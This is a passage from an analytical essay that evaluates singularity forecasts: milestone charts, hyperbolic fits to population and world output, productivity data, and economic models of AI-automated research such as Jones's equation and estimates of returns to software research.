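On a chart drawn in 2000, each gap is exactly 90 percent of the time from the earlier milestone to the present. A chart drawn in 1800 has only the first three gaps, which are 90, 90 and 92 percent of the time from the earlier milestone to 1800. Both charts show an almost perfect straight line, and on each the gap shrinks to zero in the year the chart was drawn. Moving the present by 200 years barely changes the age of events that happened tens of thousands of years ago, and those events fill most of the chart.

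Kelly overgeneralized when he said this of any log-log chart. If events came every 50 years and the list included all of them, the line would be level and would not point to a singularity. His objection applies to lists in which the gaps between events are proportional to how long ago they occurred, including Kurzweil's and Modis's.

The journalist Kevin Drum found the same problem in *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly. He already agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, but thought it was a cheat to end the chart about thirty years before the book came out. When Drum extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. He asked why the singularity was then still forty years away.

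Kurzweil replied by email that nobody may extend a log-log plot in this way. A forecast needs an ordinary time axis, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had sped up in the past, and repeated the point in his 2006 reply to Kelly, where he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He was right about the mathematics, but this means the chart cannot serve as a countdown, despite its title. Kurzweil referred both critics to his data on adoption times for a chart that people could extend, but those data are the weak basis for the ten-year doubling.

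### Hyperbolic fits and their dates

A better method is to use calendar dates and calculate the end point from the gaps between them. In the made-up list, each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the dates converge on 2000 whenever the calculation is done. This removes Kelly's problem, but not the problem of selection. A historian in 1800 would probably have added some events from 1700 and 1790, and the dates would then have converged on about 1800.

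The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of about 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. The sociologist Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolic curves to this list and to Modis's. In the formulas that Bellina and colleagues quote, milestones arrive at a rate of 1.886/(2027 - t) a year on Panov's list and 2.054/(2029 - t) on Modis's, where t is the calendar year. The curves reach infinity two years apart, in 2027 and 2029.

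| Year | Time between milestones, Panov's list | Time between milestones, Modis's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 545 years | 501 years |
| 1900 | 67 years | 63 years |
| 2000 | 14 years | 14 years |
| End of 2026 | A few months at most | About 1 year |

The close agreement between the dates is weak evidence for a singularity. Both lists include the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion, stone tools, agriculture, writing and the Industrial Revolution, and both end in the 1990s. Two lists whose events get closer together toward the same end point will give similar dates whether or not a singularity is coming.

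Korotayev did not expect a singularity like Kurzweil's. His study of the two lists, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, finds no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around 2027. He took the date as a sign that the old pattern of acceleration was about to end, and others have interpreted the similar curve for world population in much the same way.

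The dates are also very uncertain. When Bellina and colleagues refitted the two lists, they got 2058, give or take 18 years, for Modis's list and 2016, give or take 3, for Panov's. The 2016 date had already passed. They attribute the differences partly to fitting techniques and the choice of the last data point. Population forecasts have the same weakness. A forecast made in Charlemagne's time, using data up to the year 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and one made in Napoleon's time would have put it only 30 years ahead.

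The calculation of the 2058 date also contains an error. Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, but he counted them back from 2000. This puts the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure around 1970, about twenty years too late. Correcting the starting year moves the estimated singularity to 2038, with the same margin of 18 years.

Their model offers a possible cause for hyperbolic growth. It assumes that new things come from combining existing ones. Three elements can form 7 combinations, counting single elements, and ten can form 1,023, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of elements. The model gives less weight to longer combinations because they are harder to achieve. When it is fitted to Modis's list, each milestone raises the rate of further milestones by about 67 percent. That number comes from the same disputed list,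 so the good fit is not separate evidence that history works this way.

Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity disappears when time moves in separate steps instead of continuously. If the model advances one year at a time, the number of milestones may become enormous, but it is finite in every year. They also calculate the dates of the next milestones one by one. The last gap was 45 years and ended in 2015. The next two gaps are about 30 and 20 years, which gives milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which comes after the supposed singularity of 2058.

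This second calculation still leads to a singularity. Each gap is about two-thirds of the one before, so the following gaps are 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on. All the gaps after 2015 add up to about 88 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2103. Ord's analysis of separate rounds implies that the steps prevent a singularity only if they cannot keep getting shorter. They probably cannot, because people need some minimum time to build and adopt anything new, but the milestone data cannot establish that such a minimum exists.

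### Modis's slowdown and the arrival of AI

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own list, forecasting in 2002 that the rate of change was about to stop accelerating and begin to fall. He treated total change as a logistic curve, whose growth per year peaks halfway to the ceiling and then declines. The last two gaps on his list, 50 and 45 years, fit this curve better than they fit a hyperbola, because the second is hardly shorter than the first.

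Modis (2026) also gives a theoretical reason in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, comparing society to a physical system that moves from order to disorder. Complexity in such a system is low at first, peaks partway through, and is low again near the end. When milk is stirred into coffee, for example, the most intricate swirls appear before the mixture becomes uniform. But the comparison works best for a closed system, and the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. The comparison also provides no independent way to tell how far along society is.

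In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared the two trends with what had happened in the twenty years since the first forecast. On the exponential trend, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. On the logistic trend, the next milestone would come around 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

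This test was fair in one respect, because Modis had published his forecast in advance, but the exponential trend was easy to refute. It predicted gaps of 13, 7 and 3 years after 1995, a sudden drop from the 45-year gap that had just ended. Because these gaps roughly halve each time, the predicted milestones would also have converged on a date in the early 2020s. Modis called the trend exponential, but in calendar years it is close to hyperbolic. Its failure is evidence against that steep curve, but little evidence against slower kinds of acceleration.

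Modis's count of zero milestones since 1995 also depended on his judgment. The original milestones came from thirteen lists, most of them by other people, but he alone decided that no later event qualified. Someone else might have nominated the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing or deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

Three years later, Modis (2025) revised his count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepting AI as the latest milestone, with an importance comparable to that of the internet. The previous milestone was in 1995, so the gap is at most 30 years. The exponential trend had predicted 13 years and the logistic trend 38, so the result is closer to the logistic. The gap is also a third shorter than the one before it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that change had already stopped accelerating. Korotayev's curve for the same list fits worse than either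 trend, because it predicts about four milestones between 1995 and 2025.

Modis now expects the next comparable milestone around 2050 to 2052, and expects it to add less complexity than AI did. The decline he forecast has been slow to arrive. In 2022, AAI Foresight's *Tech Breakthroughs and Breakdowns; No Singularity; and more* reported his view that complexity would probably start to fall "sometime in the not too distant future", and in 2026 he still wrote that a slowdown might begin soon. He has been predicting a nearby peak for 24 years, so his forecast has the same weakness as repeated predictions that a singularity is near.

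A list could count chatbots and AI's more recent results in mathematics and in AI research as three separate milestones. The gaps between them would be only a year or two, and the milestones would seem to fit the steep curve again. But dividing AI so finely would be inconsistent with Modis's older entries, where a single milestone covers modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aviation. By that standard, everything AI has done so far is one event. The next person to make a list could use a different standard, so a fair test would require choosing the rule first and then waiting several decades.

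## Acceleration in population and economic output

World population and economic output grew at rising rates for much of the past 12,000 years, although the estimates for early periods are rough. Researchers can try to count both, so these quantities are better evidence for accelerating change than lists of inventions or other milestones, which depend on someone's judgment of which events matter. Neither population nor output has kept up that acceleration since the 1960s.

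### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that a population's growth slows as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its growth rate may rise with its size. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, used the equation

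dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is world population and a₀ and k are constants. Its solution is N = K/(t₀ - t)^k, where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which the population becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy others. The best fit had K = 179 billion and k = 0.990, which makes the curve almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The fitted t₀ was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which corresponds to Friday, November 13, 2026. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

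| Year | Population from the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 13, 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

For more than three decades after 1960, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted, but growth rates showed a problem earlier. The equation's growth rate rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000. The actual rate was already about 2 percent in the 1960s, but it then fell. Because the population was above the predicted level early on, it did not fall below that level until the mid-1990s, despite the slower growth.

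### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory of why growth should rise with population. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) supplied one by combining two older ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. If a new crop lets people produce more food, their numbers grow until income falls back to subsistence. The second is that more people have more ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a population twice as large, with the same chance of invention per person, improves its technology twice as fast.

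In Kremer's simplest model, output is Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore Ap^(α - 1). If income always returns to subsistence, population must grow 1/(1 - α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, for example, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people. If each person's research adds g to the growth rate of technology, that rate is gp, and population growth follows:

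(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 - α)

Multiplying both sides by p gives dp/dt proportional to p², the hyperbolic case with r = 2. If ideas get harder to find, each invention might add a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With α = 2/3, the population's growth rate is then proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p. This makes r equal to 5/3, so the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

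If the simple model is right, the growth rate divided by population should stay roughly constant. The table compares this prediction with Kremer's figures and one recent figure.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54% |
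| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |
| 2023 | 8,062 | 0.9% | 0.11% |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1960, the growth rate rose about 450-fold, while the last column stayed between about 0.3 and 1.1 percent. That is a good result for such a simple model, although wars and plagues interrupted the pattern. World population did not grow in the 13th century, during the Mongol invasions, and shrank in the 14th, during the Black Death.

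A correlation over time between population and technology cannot show that population caused the growth in technology, because something else might have sped up both. Kremer therefore compared regions that lost contact when rising seas flooded land bridges around 10,000 BCE. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
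|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

Levels of technology followed the same order as land area. Tasmanians lacked the boomerangs and stone tools with handles that mainland Australians had, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated a 1 in 120 chance that five regions would fall into this order at random. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of population. The model also fits the Americas poorly. With its constants set to match Europe, Asia and Africa, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometer in the Americas, a sixth of the estimate in the table.

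### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts immediately to new technology. But there is a limit to how fast people can have children, so as technology improves faster, population growth falls behind and income per person rises. For most of history, higher income meant more surviving children. Above some level of income the effect reverses, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they invest more in each child's education. Extra output then no longer produces extra people, and population growth slows.

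Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold population steady by cutting families to a little over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and the proposals they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on large families. Births per woman did fall, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations, but rising income and education account for much of the decline.

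Yakovenko tested the hyperbola again with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700. From then until 2000, he found hyperbolic growth with a singularity in 2030. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

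The end date of 2000 for hyperbolic growth is too late, because the population growth rate had been falling since the 1960s. Yakovenko's hyperbola gives a population of 8.5 billion for 2000, about 40 percent more than the actual 6.1 billion, but the gap is hard to see on his graph of the reciprocal of population.

Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's peak already looks too low, because world population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and has been growing by about 70 million a year. At that pace, it passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

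AI could restore the feedback loop between economic output and new ideas. Farming societies used extra output to support more people, some of whom had new ideas. Industrial societies put much of it into machines, which did not produce new ideas. If AI can do research, more output would pay for more AI systems, whose ideas would raise output further, and growth would no longer depend on how many children people have. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor very effectively.

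This argument can also explain why growth has not sped up recently. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the most plausible models assume that new ideas get harder to find, so a steadily growing population sustains only steady economic growth. The same models can produce faster-than-exponential growth if higher output increases the number of researchers. Whether AI would restore this feedback therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is a central question for models of automated research.

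### Roodman's hyperbola and Hanson's eras

Economic output is a better measure than population for the last two centuries because much of the growth in that period went into higher incomes. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a hyperbolic model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, apart from a small constant term and random shocks. The shocks allow for accidents of history, such as a plague that delays an invention by centuries.

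Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the growth equation used earlier, this means r = 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. When he ran the model forward from 2019, half of the simulated histories reached infinite output by 2047. The standard error of that median date is 8 years, assuming the model is correct. Other versions of the output data gave 2041 and 2060, and population alone gave 2175.

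The model fits the long run well but the recent past poorly. Growth was faster than it predicts in the 19th century, and has fallen increasingly below its predictions since 1960. Ignoring the shocks, a hyperbola with this exponent that becomes infinite in 2047 should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, the same exponent would move the date to about 2069.

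Roodman thinks the result could point to a huge increase in output, most plausibly through AI, or to a collapse, though he does not expect output to become infinite. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the model's explosion turned into a crash. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a constant rate. If every input responds to output, growth tends to explode or die out.

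In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson interpreted much the same history as a few long eras of steady growth. He fitted two models to estimates of world output since 2 million BCE. The first is a sum of exponentials. The second, which he prefers, also lets each transition between eras be abrupt or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, added exponentials | Doubling time, preferred model |
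|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The average error was under 2 percent for both of Hanson's models and 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But this comparison favors Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three. A better test used only data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold in the 20th century, while the added exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred model predicted 22-fold.

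In Roodman's model, growth should rise year by year, so each decade without a rise is evidence against the model, whereas in Hanson's, growth can stay steady for a long time and then jump within a few years. In Hanson's preferred model, each era's growth was more than 100 times as fast as the last, and another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. His estimates of when this might happen are much less certain. One method gave 2067 or 2075, while another gave 1976 or 1996, which had already passed when he wrote.

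Steady growth since 1960 fits Hanson's approach better, but it does not fit his preferred model. In that model, the world is in the middle of a slow shift toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11 percent a year. The doubling time should therefore have been falling below 15 years, but the latest doubling took 19.

### What ancient data can settle

Choosing between a smooth curve and a series of steps requires good data from around the steps, but no such data exist. Kremer's series has only five population estimates between 10,000 and 2000 BCE, when farming spread. Roodman uses error ranges of 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700.

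Even these ranges may be too narrow. Von Foerster's equation gives 95 million people for the year 1, and Kremer's source gives 170 million. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, gives about 300 million. Agreement between sources is also weak evidence of accuracy, because many authors copied or adjusted earlier estimates.

The figures for early output are weaker still, because they are mostly derived from population estimates. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BCE and fills in most of the gap between then and 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from the link between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson relied partly on an estimate of half a million people.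 Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in that estimate, and the original assumptions give 9.65 million.

Some of these errors have only a modest effect on the forecast. When Roodman raised or lowered all his output figures, changing the oldest by a factor of 2.7, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Changing the method of estimating early incomes had a larger effect. With data up to 2000, his series gave a median date of 2031, while DeLong's gave 2022. The long-run rise in growth rates is therefore reasonably well established, but its exact shape is uncertain. Hanson's forecast has a further weakness, because there have been only two changes of era to generalize from.

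### Slower productivity growth since 1970

Output can grow simply because more people work or companies buy more machines, so economists also measure total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital cannot explain. TFP is their usual, if imperfect, measure of technological progress. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated how fast TFP grew in the United States.

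| Period | Annual growth in US TFP | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% | 151 years |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years |

Gordon argues that growth slowed because electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern chemistry transformed nearly every part of life, and could do so only once. Computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work, and their boost to productivity lasted about a decade. Critics reply that official statistics miss free services and improvements in quality. But statistics also missed many of the gains from clean water and electric light, so this error could explain the slowdown only if it is larger now than it was then.

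Gordon's figures are strong evidence against continuous acceleration in the leading economy, because productivity growth fell while computing power grew enormously. They are weaker evidence about the future, because earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Nobody knows whether this one will.

In *Is Growth Additive?* (February 2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon go further and reject even exponential growth in total factor productivity (TFP). They find that, across countries and periods, TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1 percent at first but by only 0.5 percent when it reaches 200. In the growth equation, r would be 0. In an earlier version, Philippon found that the size of the yearly gain changed in the late 1600s,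 the early 1800s and around 1930. This pattern is closer to Hanson's steps than to a hyperbola, and it does not rule out another jump.

A single good quarter cannot establish such a jump. US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but it was only 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier. This annual gain is above the 1.2 percent a year that Gordon forecast for 2015 to 2040, but well below the 2.8 percent average from 1920 to 1970.

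### Huebner's count of innovations per person

The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in 2005 that innovation was declining. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. US patents per person had peaked in 1915.

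Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Critics raise much the same objection to his own milestones. The futurist John Smart argued that a growing share of innovation happens inside machines, where historians are unlikely to notice it.

Huebner's conclusion also depends on dividing by population. A rate of seven innovations a year per billion people amounts to about four a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, a more than tenfold increase in the total. His result contradicts Kremer's simplest assumption, that each person's chance of inventing something stays constant, but it is compatible with ideas getting harder to find while more people look for them. The decline in patents per person has since reversed. In 2019 the US patent office granted American inventors about 510 patents per million people, compared with about 430 per million in 1915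 for inventors of all nationalities. Changes in patent law and business strategy may explain much of that rise, so patents are poor evidence for either side.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In a 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were about to cause a sharp acceleration in economic growth. In his model, this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labor and other ordinary inputs. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take over a growing share of the economy as they get cheaper, and growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays the same. If it is below 1, the work that computers cannot do limits growth.

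In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. The ratio of capital's income to labor's income then rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share of income to go from a third to 90 percent, that ratio must rise 18-fold, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 18^5, or about 1.9 million. An economy could therefore be heading for a singularity for decades before it became obvious, so Nordhaus tested for early signs.

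Nordhaus used six signs to judge whether a singularity was approaching. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two of them: productivity growth should speed up, and capital's share of income should move toward 100 percent. Productivity growth was slowing down. Capital's share has risen in the United States since 2000, but labor still receives more than half of business income. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson reports that four of the six trends were the opposite of what the model requires. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

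The tests are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary computers had already started an economic singularity. The 2100 date is less certain because it assumes that machines will keep replacing labor about as easily as before. AI that can do most kinds of work, including research, would raise the elasticity, and that change could not appear in data from before such systems existed.

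## What happens when machines do the research

Good's feedback loop could turn steady growth in computing into acceleration if computers took over the research behind Moore's law. Whether the loop leads to a singularity depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how long each cycle takes.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published one of the earliest mathematical models of the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, computers do all the research and each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next, as in the earlier example of Good's loop. If the first doubling takes two years, speed doubles infinitely many times in 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

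In Solomonoff's own model, someone also has to buy the artificial researchers. It has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

(dx/dt)/x = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, as a multiple of the human community at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1. As artificial researchers join, computing gets cheaper faster, and the same budget buys more of them.

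If R is 1, the first year's budget would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c then becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget. He expected 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain to cost $100 million by about 2025. With a budget of $10 million a year, c would then become infinite in 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

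Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that computers doing research could produce a singularity even if discoveries improved computing much less than he first assumed. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. He thought the assumption that knowledge multiplies speed was too optimistic, because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect. He still got a singularity when speed grew only with the square of knowledge, but when speed grew in proportion to knowledge, the result was ordinary exponential growth.

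His 2003 equations showed more exactly how fast machines must improve to produce a singularity. In Ord's restatement, the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor of more than n × log n × log log n, and so on. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth works n times as fast. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Ten of them take about 6 years and a thousand take about 15, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years.

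### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Both models leave out the possibility that each improvement takes more work than the last. Recent models include it by starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 - β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of technology is proportional to 1/A^β, so if β is 0.5, the growth rate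 halves each time A quadruples.

Human researchers can therefore keep technology growing at a steady rate only if their numbers keep rising. AI changes this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do, and let C be the amount of computing that runs AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The supply of AI labor is then

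L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ - β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ - β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β is greater, growth is slower than exponential.

Small differences in the exponents have large effects. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2, and swapping the two values lowers it to 0.8. In the table, efficiency starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would double it every two years.

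| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 32 | 370 |
| 14 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |
| 14.4 | 32 | 147 | Infinite |

When r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent more time, and efficiency after t years is (1 + 0.069t)^5 times its starting level. Progress in the second case keeps slowing, but it is still rapid, with efficiency rising about 280-fold in thirty years.

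Ord points out that the amount of AI labor explodes in this equation because the researchers become more numerous, not smarter. The result may therefore understate what would happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Computer chips are the best-known case of research getting harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This contradicts the simple version of Solomonoff's model, in which every doubling takes the same amount of research.

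But the finding is weaker evidence against the feedback loop than it may seem. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, a millionfold increase. If an 18-fold rise in researchers was enough to offset the added difficulty of a millionfold improvement, β is only about a fifth of λ. Had the researchers been artificial and their numbers grown in line with the transistor count, there would have been far more of them than the work required. However, better chips also need new equipment and factories, which researchers cannot supply just by thinking faster.

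For AI software, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β instead of r. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, so they have the same threshold, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and r is 1.1. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

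Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ege Erdil and two colleagues made the estimate for chess. Ho and Whitfill made the highest central estimate, which is for language models, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They also made one of the two estimates for computer vision, and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought made the other.

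| Software | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (2025, Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (2025, Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI models, mainly the computing needed to run them (2026) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. In Tadepalli's estimate, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio is therefore barely above 1, and a small change in either growth rate could bring it below 1.

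Estimates of efficiency growth also disagree widely. The computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another method, which counts only improvements that help models of every size, gives growth of 9 percent a year. Dividing each rate by the same growth in research staff gives a ratio of about 1.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

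The simple equation also treats a large number of AI researchers as a substitute for better ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must grow rapidly. Otherwise, the tasks left to people delay the rest of the research. A growing share cannot sustain the acceleration by itself, however, because a fixed amount of computing then has to cover more tasks.

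The second condition looks easier to meet, with a ratio of 3.45 and a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people still did most of the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three steps:

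- Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1 percent increase in effort eventually yields about a 1 percent increase in efficiency.
- A 1 percent increase in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
- To close the loop, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop was not yet sustaining itself. They expect the gain per point to keep rising, because an added point helps research more when the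 model is already capable.

An acceleration could also end early if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose half the computing in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it cannot. Even an unlimited improvement in the first process would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

The exponent λ may not stay constant either. Jones's equation implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion whether there are 100 or 100 million to begin with. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because research speeds up only if people can divide it into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The article still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but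 a falling λ could delay it.

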